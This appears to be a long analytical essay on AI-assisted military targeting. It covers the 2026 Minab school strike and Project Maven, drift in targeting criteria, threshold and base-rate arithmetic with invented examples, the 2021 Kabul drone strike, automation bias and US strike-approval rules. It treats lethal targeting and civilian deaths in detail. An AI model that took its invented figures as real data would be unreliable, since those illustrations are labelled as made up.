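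Officers may have skipped a check they were supposed to make. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are expected to compare it with newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer. The report adds that Iran's navy had never been a high priority for the DIA. A fuller procedure, called target vetting, tests the intelligence behind a target but is optional. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would omit vetting on the first day of a campaign. Nobody has established whether Central Command used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a withering career field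 that he already struggled to staff in 2017.

Lack of time is not a strong excuse. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, but analysts could have checked fixed sites such as schools before the war. If comparing old and new pictures took 30 minutes per site, 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, which 63 analysts could finish in an eight-hour shift. The real work may take longer, and the order for a large assault came only in the last days of February, but the check was still well within the US military's means.

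Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the internal inquiry, said the causes included old intelligence, old imagery, overreliance on AI and cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff. With Maven's help, staff had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Defense One argues that the strike shows Maven moving the process faster than people can validate its steps.

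In March, other officials had told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human one. Semafor's sources also blamed people. As its report points out, reviewers who had only outdated information and no comparison between old and new images had little reason to doubt the label.

Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was also used in Maven. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Neither account links Claude to the choice of the school.

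The March officials and Bloomberg's sources were probably answering different questions. No evidence has emerged that software misclassified the school as a naval building, and Woodcock and Dorsey complain that public debate has centred on that narrow possibility. Maven could have contributed without misidentifying anything if staff assumed that a modern system would have flagged an obvious contradiction and so did not look for one. Just Security similarly suggests that AI may have "laundered" the old error by giving it a false air of analytical confidence.

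Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That may well be an accurate description of what the company had agreed to provide. It also implies that the staff who expected Maven to flag bad data had misunderstood what it did, and that the military was relying on a check that did not exist.

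### The unpublished inquiry

President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. By 11 March a preliminary US inquiry had found American forces at fault, and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). A general from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, which Central Command then held. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

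Meanwhile the military had not completed its standard review of the strike. In such a review, analysts first establish what the weapon hit and how badly. In a third stage, normally done by the DIA, they examine all the available intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the mission. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and that omitting it for such a notable strike was unprecedented. They suspected that leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment of US attacks on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims and the agency's director lost his job. A US official told CNN instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took time because the failures went back years. One of the sources replied that the military could have done both at once.

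In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest. No news outlet appears to have reported its release since the elections, so the public still knows of its findings only through anonymous officials. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

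### Negligence or a war crime

The school was not a lawful target. Under the treaty definition that Just Security applies, a building is a military objective only if it contributes to military action "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so its use in 2013 was irrelevant. The law also presumes that schools are civilian in cases of doubt, but this protects a school only if someone has a doubt, and an officer reading the database would have seen an ordinary naval building. CNN reported a warning that the intelligence was years old, which was a reason to doubt it.

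Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Just Security doubts that Central Command met this duty, since the site was fixed, American satellites could photograph it freely, and even commercial images showed a school. It considers the failure to verify a separate violation from the attack on a civilian building. The United States takes a more lenient view of attacks on civilian buildings, holding that they are lawful if the attacker believed reasonably and in good faith that the target was military. Under that standard, an honest belief based on a record that nobody had checked for years would still have to be reasonable.

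Just Security argues that an error from a stale database falls well short of a war crime, because the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, covers only intentional attacks on civilian objects. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but the analysis uses it as a guide to how US allies see the law. It considers a court-martial for dereliction of duty more realistic, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. The prosecutor would have to show that a particular person had a duty to check or update the data, knew or should have known of that duty, and neglected it.

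In September, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It said the school was "clearly identifiable" and concluded that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department replied that it did not consider the report credible.

The disagreement is largely about what commanders knew. Just Security's analysis assumes that nobody had specifically warned them of the wrong label. The warnings that CNN describes were about the age of the intelligence in general, so they would show that commanders accepted a risk of hitting wrong targets, not that they knew this label was wrong. Lawyers disagree on whether accepting such a risk is a war crime or very serious negligence. The unpublished report could help establish what commanders knew and whether anyone reassessed the target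 between the first missile and the later ones. According to Just Security, the principal had moved pupils to a prayer room after the first impact, and the second missile hit that room.

### Changes to Maven since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's shift, by November, to promoting its work on civilian protection in Washington.

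Erfan takes the new features as a sign that Maven had exactly the gap investigators blamed. The features show that someone could have built the check earlier, but not that its absence caused the strike. They would probably have helped, since the pictures so plainly contradicted the label.

However, Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence database. If Maven flags a school and an analyst drops the building from today's list, the old entry stays in the database and can appear on the next list. The 2019 note was correct, but it too sat in a system that could not change the record. And if CNN's sources are right that commanders bypassed the alerts they already had, they could bypass the new ones too.

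### A label that was once true

Minab differs from the drone campaigns and from Lavender because nobody had widened the targeting criterion or chosen a more convenient proxy. The Revolutionary Guard naval base was a lawful target throughout. The label "part of the base" was accurate when someone first entered it, but nobody updated the record when the building changed.

The condition was also easy to observe. Drone crews in Pakistan could not see what role a man had in an armed group, but anyone who looked at a recent picture of the Minab site with the right question in mind could have seen the playground. The stored label was a proxy for a fact that the military could have checked directly.

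Labels of this kind lose accuracy at a rate that is easy to work out. Suppose that a military has a list of 1,000 sites, all correctly labelled, and that 1 percent of those still in military use pass into civilian use each year. If nobody updates the list:

share of labels still correct after ten years = 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 90 percent

About 96 of the 1,000 sites are now civilian, and without expiry dates their entries look the same as the others. A yearly check against new pictures would keep the number of civilian sites to about ten or fewer. If the check only confirmed that each entry was still in the database, the number would stay at about 96, and each entry would show a recent review date.

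The rate in the example is invented, and nobody has published the real one. The number of wrong sites a force hits depends on that rate and on how much of the list it can attack before anyone notices. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran were ten times as many as was possible before Maven. Attacking 100 randomly chosen sites from the example list would hit about ten civilian ones, and attacking all 1,000 would hit 96, even if the software added no errors of its own.

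## How criteria drifted, and how much automation explains

At Minab the drift was in the age of the data, one of the five places where drift can occur. The other cases are more mixed. In the table, "documented" means an official text, a leaked record or a named official supports the entry, and "alleged" means the entry depends on anonymous sources. "Not shown" means only that no public evidence establishes it.

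| | Definition of the target | Sign used | Threshold | Record of outcomes | Age of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan and Yemen | Documented: far beyond senior leaders | Documented: behaviour in place of names | Alleged: "reasonable" was enough | Alleged: unidentified men counted as combatants | Not shown |
| Haymaker | Not shown | Documented: a phone stood for its owner | Not shown | Documented: people who were not targets labelled enemies | Not shown |
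| SKYNET (a test) | Documented: "courier" loosened in the training data | Documented: travel and phone habits in place of contacts | Not shown | Documented: phones under surveillance counted as successes | Not shown |
| Lavender | Alleged: all members, then police and others | Alleged: resemblance to known members | Alleged: lowered when targets ran short | Alleged: no check on who had died | Alleged: phones had changed hands |
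| Maven and Minab | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Alleged: a school still listed as part of a base |

Lavender is the only case with an entry in all five places, and all five are alleged. The documented entries all come from US programmes of a decade or more ago, mostly because their classified records leaked. The Minab entry counts as alleged even though satellite pictures prove that the building had become a school, because unnamed officials are the main source for what the database contained and the Pentagon has not published its report.

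The "not shown" entries are not very reassuring. Maven's detection software, for instance, must have some threshold for marking a shape as a vehicle, but nobody has said publicly what it is or whether it has changed.

### What a lower threshold adds

Lowering a threshold takes seconds, and its effect is easy to underestimate. In an invented population of 1,000,000 adults, 20,000 are fighters. At a strict setting, the software flags as fighters half of the actual fighters and 0.1 percent of the civilians. A looser setting raises those shares to 80 percent of the fighters and 2 percent of the civilians.

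| | Strict setting | Looser setting | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 10,000 | 16,000 | 6,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 980 | 19,600 | 18,620 |
| All flagged | 10,980 | 35,600 | 24,620 |
| Share who are fighters | 91% | 45% | 24% |

Even a false positive rate of 2 percent puts many civilians on the list, because there are 49 civilians for every fighter. The number of civilians listed rises twentyfold, and precision falls from 91 to 45 percent. The 45 percent overstates the benefit of lowering the threshold, because it includes the 10,000 fighters whom the strict setting had already found. Only about 24 percent of the people added are fighters. An officer deciding whether to lower the threshold needs the last column, which shows about three more civilians on the list for each extra fighter.

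If the army had checked a sample at the strict setting, it would have measured 91 percent precision, and it might well keep quoting that figure after the change. The names at the top of the list would be as reliable as before. Officers working down the list would reach the weaker cases only later, when they might already be used to trusting the software.

### A label that is easy to collect

Even if the threshold stays the same, the scores can come to measure the wrong thing. Machine-learning researchers have studied how this happens, mostly in hospitals, courts and tax offices, where outsiders can sometimes get the data.

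*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the classic study of a badly chosen label. It examined software that US health systems used to pick patients for an extra-care programme aimed at people with complex health needs. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, because insurance claims contain costs and no single number measures health.

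The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with their later health records. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than equally sick White patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the software rated them as healthier than they were. If patients with the same score had been equally sick, Black patients would have made up 46.5 percent of those automatically identified, instead of 17.7 percent.

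To isolate the cause, the researchers trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7 percent Black when it predicted active chronic conditions. Anyone who had tested the original software only against costs would have found nothing wrong.

If Abraham's sources are right, affiliation with Hamas served as a proxy in Gaza, as cost did in the hospital. Affiliation was easier to establish than a fighting role, and the two coincided often enough to make it look like a good substitute.

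Human review did little to correct the hospital's scores. Doctors received background information on patients above the 55th percentile and decided whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random among those with the same scores would have given 18.3 percent, and chance could explain the difference. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9 percent.

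*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025) found a similar problem in the selection of tax returns for audit. It analysed about 148 million US returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. The Internal Revenue Service does not record race, yet it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Much of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers, and software largely selected which of their returns to audit.

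That software was built to find wrongly claimed credits, not unpaid tax in general. In simulations, selecting the same number of claimants by total unpaid tax would have uncovered more money and led to fewer audits of Black taxpayers. Each audit would also have cost more, because business income is harder to check than whether a child qualifies. As with health costs, the category that was cheaper to check differed from the one that mattered, and the difference mainly harmed one group, in this case Black taxpayers.

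### Outcomes seen only for some people

A classifier also needs data on how its cases turned out, and often the outcome is known only for people someone chose to examine. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the standard name for this problem, "selective labels", and gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court.

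A model trained only on cases that people chose to test can do worse than chance on the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models predicted who would then have a stent or bypass. The researchers scored them by how often they ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients, but only 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting serious heart trouble within 30 days among untested patients.

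The way doctors chose whom to test explains this. They tested a patient with a normal ECG only if something else was worrying, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG could therefore go with real disease, and a model would learn that association even though it did not hold for untested patients. Among untested patients, models trained on types of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709, but one trained on unstable angina, which often leaves no trace on an ECG, scored 0.310.

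The comparison is imperfect because the outcome was different in the two groups, and the researchers used past records rather than a system in use. But the same thing could easily happen in intelligence work. In the invented example below, investigators look into half of the men who travel often, simply because they travel, but look into a man who stays at home only if an informant names him.

| | Men who travel often | Men who stay at home |
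|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fighters | 100 | 100 |
| Men investigated | 500 | 50 |
| Fighters among those investigated | 50 (10%) | 40 (80%) |
| Fighters among the rest | 50 (10%) | 60 (6%) |

Travel is unrelated to fighting here, since one man in ten is a fighter in each group. But software trained on the investigated men would treat staying at home as a very strong sign of a fighter. Among the uninvestigated men, those who stay at home are less likely to be fighters than those who travel. Testing the software on more investigated men would not reveal the mistake. Lavender's list of known members raised a related problem, because it included only the members Israel had already found.

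The IRS gets around this problem by auditing a small random sample of taxpayers as well as the ones it suspects. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of those random audits to work out what other selection rules would have found. An army cannot attack a random sample of people to learn who they were. It often does not learn even who its chosen targets were, as in Haymaker, and it learns nothing about the fighters its method missed unless it identifies them in some other way.

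*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes an extreme mathematical case in which, once the decision-maker starts using a model, every person whose outcome it can observe has the same feature and the same result. A decision-maker that learned only from those people would never see anything to contradict the model.

### Predictions that shape later data

A model's predictions can also change the data engineers use to train the next version. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommendation system that starts out unbiased. A positive recommendation raises the chance of a positive outcome by 20 percent, a negative one lowers it by as much, and the system keeps retraining on the results. After about 10,000 steps, its estimates settle about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other.

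Policing has a similar problem, because police find more crime where they patrol. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) models software that allocates patrols in Baltimore. After about a year of simulated patrols, police were spread less evenly among neighbourhoods than on the first day.

The usual measures may not reveal the change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study of hospital records in which repeated updates could raise the false positive rate while the ranking score looked stable. A targeting list could likewise keep roughly the same order while more and more civilians crossed the threshold. In the hospital study, retraining on the full history held up better than updating on recent cases alone.

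In medicine, acting on a prediction often makes the software look less accurate than it is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a warning that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall. Doctors treat the patient, the pressure doesn't fall, and the warning looks like a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated such treatment in response to a published model's predictions and found that the model's measured accuracy dropped sharply, although the model had not changed.

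A strike can make a wrong prediction look correct if the attacker records the unidentified dead as enemies. Suppose a force trains its software on 500 confirmed fighters and then attacks 500 people whom the software flags. Only 225 of them, or 45 percent, are fighters, but the force records all 500 as enemies and retrains the software. Its 1,000 examples of fighters now include 275 civilians, so the next version will flag more people like them.

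No public evidence shows that an army has retrained targeting software on its own strikes in this way. People can create the same loop without software, as the CIA apparently did in Pakistan by striking vehicles that had visited the sites of earlier strikes.

### Widening without a classifier

The campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen are the main evidence against blaming automation. The definition, the signs, the threshold and the record all seem to have drifted there, although no classifier is known to have chosen targets. Bush's advisers loosened the rules in early 2008, four years before the SKYNET test.

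Demand for targets is a better explanation. Hayden at the CIA and, reportedly, Netanyahu in Israel complained that there were too few strikes. When leaders want more strikes than the existing standard of evidence allows, a force can gather more evidence or accept less, which is quicker.

Leaders also changed who counted as a target, which they could do without computers. For example, the Israeli military reportedly extended the category "human target" to junior members of Hamas's military wing, and the Trump administration designated drug cartels as terrorist organisations.

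Somalia comes closest to a before-and-after test of automation, but it cannot separate the effect of automation from that of a change in the rules for strikes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's study, reports that about one in seven alleged US strikes were followed by reports of dead or injured civilians before Maven arrived, and more than one in five afterwards. One or two very deadly attacks would distort this measure less than they would the death toll. But with 64 strikes in the first period and 153 in the second, chance could produce a gap of that size. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had also declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and strikes there had previously had to meet a standard of near certainty.

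### The white Corolla in Kabul

The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how people can convince themselves that a target is valid without an automated score. Three days earlier, a bombing by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American troops and more than 100 civilians at the airport. Troops there expected another attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of U.S. Central Command, explained what followed in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

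Intelligence indicated that ISIS-K planners were using a certain compound and that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. The military had as many as six Reaper drones watching the compound when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. Two men got out, collected a bag and drove off. The drones followed the car for about eight hours, to offices and houses, while its occupants picked up passengers and loaded and unloaded containers. The team watching judged some of the containers to be explosives. At 4:53 p.m., when the car was parked in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the team fired a missile that killed ten civilians, including as many as seven children.

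Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reviews the signs. Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan. The bag was a laptop bag that the driver, Ahmadi, had received from his boss. The containers held water he was taking home because his supply there was unreliable. Many people in Kabul could have shown the same sequence of signs on an ordinary working day, so it gave the team little reason to think that Ahmadi was a bomber.

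Only the visit to the compound seems to have been very informative, and even that is disputed. McKenzie insisted that ISIS-K used the compound, citing rockets fired from it at the airport less than a day later. Just Security calls the compound misidentified. Even if McKenzie is right, ISIS-K's use of the compound was evidence about the place, not the people who visited it.

Once the team suspected the car, they read ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reported that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he found no violation of law and no criminal negligence by any individual, and called the failure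 an "aggregate process breakdown".

The team also misread the fireball after the missile hit. It was larger than the warhead should have caused, and they took it for a second explosion from a bomb in the car. Investigators later decided that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. The strike could have been recorded as a success on this false confirmation if reports of dead children had not prompted a review of the footage.

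No public account says that software chose the car. McKenzie said his forces selected it "based on its movement" at the compound. The case is also evidence that more time for human review would not solve the problem, since this team had eight hours, while Lavender's reviewers reportedly had 20 seconds. McKenzie was not entirely consistent about the time available, saying that the strike was not rushed but also that his forces lacked the time to establish a pattern of life.

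### What automation adds

If drift happens without classifiers, automation is not its root cause. It could still make drift faster, larger and harder to notice.

In an automated system, changing a single setting can change the standard for everyone at once. Relaxing the targeting rules for Pakistan in 2008 took a series of White House meetings, and enough people knew about the change for reporters to find out. Lavender's threshold reportedly changed from day to day, while officers elsewhere in the system could keep using the same procedure and the same word, "operative".

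Automation also greatly reduces the time each extra target takes. If building a case by hand takes 50 hours, a thousand hours produces 20 targets. At 20 seconds a name, the same time is enough for 180,000 names, nearly five times as many as Lavender reportedly marked. A team that can manage only 20 cases will presumably start with the people it knows most about. The time needed for each case therefore worked as a rough filter against weak evidence, although nobody designed it for that purpose. According to one officer, the supply of bombs had replaced evidence as the limit in Gaza.

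Finally, a score can hide the reasons for suspecting someone. State Department officials could joke about "three guys doing jumping jacks" because they knew what the CIA was looking for. A score of 83 is much harder to object to. The Kabul strike team at least knew that they were following a Corolla, and someone who knew the city could have told them how little that meant. A reviewer who sees only a name and a score can't use that kind of knowledge.

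These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them in a war. The case for a large effect is strongest in Gaza. Israel had reportedly not tracked junior members before the war, so without some way to identify them, a decision to target them all would have produced few names. If so, Lavender allowed the army to act on its wider definition of a target against thousands of named people within weeks, though it did not cause the army to widen that definition. Without such software, an army could still have bombed whole districts, so civilian deaths might not have been lower.

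Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, which compares six surveillance and policing systems in six countries, including Lavender. They find that the harm came from choices by developers, officials and users, and did not depend on highly capable models. In Xinjiang, for example, Chinese police collected data with advanced computer vision but used simple rules to decide whom to detain. Their material on Lavender comes largely from Abraham's reporting, so it is not separate evidence about Gaza. They add that Lavender is allegedly no longer in use, partly because of international pressure, though nobody has confirmed this.

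### Whether software is easier to inspect

Some people make a serious argument that software should reduce drift. Two analysts may disagree about whether a man is suspicious, and the same analyst may judge differently when tired, but a classifier gives the same answer to the same data. It can also record each score, each change of threshold and the data behind them. The Israeli officer called B. made part of this argument when he defended relying on Lavender.

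Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, its scores and the quantity it was built to predict, so they could trace the bias to one decision and test alternatives on the same patients. Nobody can rerun the Kabul team's eight hours with the word "Corolla" removed from the intelligence, but the army could in principle retrain Lavender without the civil defence workers and see whose scores fell.

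Amsterdam went further and dismantled SlimmeCheck, the software it had built to detect welfare fraud. Sania and colleagues report that it did so after a series of bias audits. During testing and preparations for a pilot, developers had discovered that the software was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people without Dutch citizenship. The city had disclosed the results of its pilot and allowed outsiders to evaluate the software.

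But people can inspect software only as far as its owner allows. Health systems applied tools like the hospital algorithm to about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates, yet the researchers could explain that algorithm's bias only because they had unusual access. Israel has released nothing comparable about Lavender. An outside investigator could use logs only if the army kept them and handed them over, and even an internal reviewer would need permission to ask what the label meant.

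Consistent criteria are an improvement when they are right, but consistency also spreads mistakes. An analyst with a mistaken idea about shopkeepers harms the people in his own files, while a classifier with the same mistake applies it to the whole population, and none of the cases go to a colleague with a different view. This removes disagreement among analysts, which could be the first sign that the criteria are wrong.

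On balance, the argument shows that automated targeting could be easier to check than human judgement, but it does not show that this has happened in practice. The argument is strongest when an army wants to know its error rate, and it has little force when the army has stopped finding out whom it killed.

### What carries over from civilian classifiers

The arithmetic of thresholds and base rates holds in any setting, and so does the lesson about labels. If engineers train software to predict contact, cost or affiliation, it will predict only that, however accurate it is. Knowing the outcomes of only some cases is likely to be a worse problem in war than in medicine, because hospitals learn how most of their patients fare.

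That knowledge lets outsiders catch failures. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, when researchers tested the model at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 percent of all hospital stays. The researchers could calculate this because they had a list of the patients who had developed sepsis. For most of the strikes described above, no outsider has an equivalent list, and sometimes the military doesn't either.

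Civilian and targeting software both face people who try to evade them, so the difference is partly one of degree. Tax cheats adapt, and the IRS keeps its selection rules confidential so that people cannot plan around them. But armed groups have far stronger reasons to change their habits. Fighters who learn that phones are used to aim missiles may stop carrying them, while civilians who don't know how the software selects targets go on as before. A sign that worked at first could then pick out mostly civilians. Civilian software seldom faces a shift that fast, so its record over several years is weak evidence of how long a targeting model would stay accurate.

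The lack of appeal matters for accuracy as well as for justice. A taxpayer who disputes an audit can send in documents, appeal within the agency and then go to court, and each successful appeal identifies a mistake the agency might otherwise have missed. A man on a target list usually doesn't know he is on it. If the strike kills him, relatives, reporters or the military's own investigators have to identify any mistake.

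## The reviews that were in place and what they missed

In 2011 and 2012, a US drone strike in Yemen or Somalia needed the approval of seven decision-makers, including the president. The military had to confirm through two independent forms of intelligence, with no contradicting intelligence, that the target belonged to an approved terrorist group. A single dissent stopped the operation. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* draws this account from the leaked Pentagon study of those strikes. But the approvals covered only the intended target, so they did not protect the two people whom the April 2012 strike in Yemen killed instead.

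### One person, many recommendations

The last check before a strike is usually a person who approves it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, can lead that person to follow bad advice and to stop looking for problems the machine has not flagged.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated the second effect in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it, even though the gauges showed both groups the same information. Staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence may have made a similar mistake before the Minab strike.

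The problem also led to the deaths of three airmen in the 2003 Iraq war, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

Not everyone defers to machines, however. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance was greatest among those who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers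 finished collecting data by mid-2023, when far fewer people used AI. The study is therefore stronger evidence that training matters than it is of how often a targeting officer would defer today.

In a later experiment that came closer to targeting, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. No real lives were at stake, and professionals might resist better, but the volunteers had no reason to think the robot knew more than they did.

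An officer has a much better reason to defer to software that is usually right. In an invented example, software recommends 300 people as targets, of whom 270 are fighters and 30 are civilians. A reviewer who judges each case correctly 70 percent of the time will initially object to targeting 21 of the civilians, but also 81 of the fighters.

| | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Share who are fighters |
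|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 270 | 30 | 90% |
| Reviewer gives way in two-thirds of disagreements | 243 | 23 | 91% |
| Reviewer always holds firm | 189 | 9 | 95% |

About four in five of the reviewer's objections are wrong. If anyone tells him so, he will learn to object less often, as the officers using Lavender reportedly did before their checks shrank to about 20 seconds. Reviewers told to be more sceptical would save some civilians but also reject many correct recommendations. To make fewer of both kinds of error, a reviewer needs information the software lacks, such as a recent photograph or a source who knows the man.

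In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The arithmetic supports their concern when the approver sees only the recommendation.

### What the lawyers reviewed

Military lawyers review planned strikes, which US Africa Command calls deliberate strikes, and examine the compiled intelligence to decide whether the people targeted are lawful combatants. They are well placed to notice when a commander widens the definition of a target, for example from fighters to financiers. They are much less likely to notice a bad label, because they apply the law to the facts in the file. If the file wrongly says that a building is part of a naval base, a lawyer who applies the law correctly will still conclude that it is a lawful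 target.

Defensive strikes, which protect US or partner forces in imminent danger, get less scrutiny. The regional command typically authorises them, and they do not need White House approval.

The lawyers also work for the government whose strikes they review. In February 2025, the Trump administration fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the removals were necessary to prevent "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief", though he also said he wanted the best possible legal advice. Nobody has shown that the firings changed a particular targeting decision, but they gave other lawyers a reason to hesitate before objecting.

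### Presidential rules from 2013 to 2025

Presidents have added their own rules for counterterrorism strikes, which are often stricter than the law of armed conflict. Under Obama, the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required "near certainty", except in extraordinary circumstances, that a lawful target was present and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. Officials also had to conclude that capture was not feasible and that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat.

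Under the guidance, an agency that wanted to kill a named person had to prepare a profile noting gaps in the intelligence and any contradictory reports. Senior officials then had to consider credible information that cast doubt on the case. This gave them a chance to catch a weak proxy, but only if the agency recognised it as weak.

A separate procedure covered targets other than named individuals. The declassified text gives vehicle bombs and explosives stores as examples, but The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its "Playbook" For Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* interprets the procedure as also covering signature strikes on groups of people. That interpretation is consistent with the signature strike that killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi in Yemen two years after the guidance took effect.

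Trump replaced the White House's 2013 guidance with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* in 2017, and Joe Biden replaced that with the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* in October 2022. The table compares the three documents.

| | 2013 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must pose a threat | The particular target | The group | The named individual |
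| Who approves | Agency head for most named targets, if senior officials agree; otherwise the president | The president for a new group and some other cases; an approval can cover a whole campaign | The president, for each named person |
| Unidentified targets | Separate procedure | No need to distinguish them from named targets | Special exception required |
| Harm to civilians | Near certainty of none | Near certainty of none, with variations possible | Near certainty of none, with exceptions possible |
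| Certainty that the target is present | Near certainty | Not visible in the released text | Censored |

The 2017 change mattered most for ordinary members of armed groups. Under Obama's rules, an official had to explain why a particular man threatened Americans. Trump's rules allowed a strike if the man's group threatened Americans, he was a lawful target, and killing him would contribute to a campaign against the group.

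Biden's rules restricted signature strikes by requiring presidential approval for each individual. The New York Times' *Biden Rules Tighten Limits on Drone Strikes* (2023) concluded that this was a ban, but the president could approve exceptions, some in advance as part of a plan for a country. The rules also exempted strikes in defence of partner forces, which made up most US drone strikes in the preceding years, chiefly in Somalia. The newspaper took the length of the censored passage about identifying the target as a sign that the standard was only "reasonable certainty".

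In all three versions, the effect of the near-certainty rule depended on whom officials counted as civilians. Biden administration officials reviewing the 2017 rules told The New York Times in 2021 that some country plans had kept the near-certainty standard for women and children but required only reasonable certainty for adult men. If so, the rules themselves allowed more doubt based on age and sex.

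"Near certainty" is also a judgement, and the published rules don't define it with a number. If it meant 95 percent, about 20 of 400 strikes would still harm civilians even if officials judged perfectly. To check whether officials met the standard, someone would have to investigate what happened after each strike.

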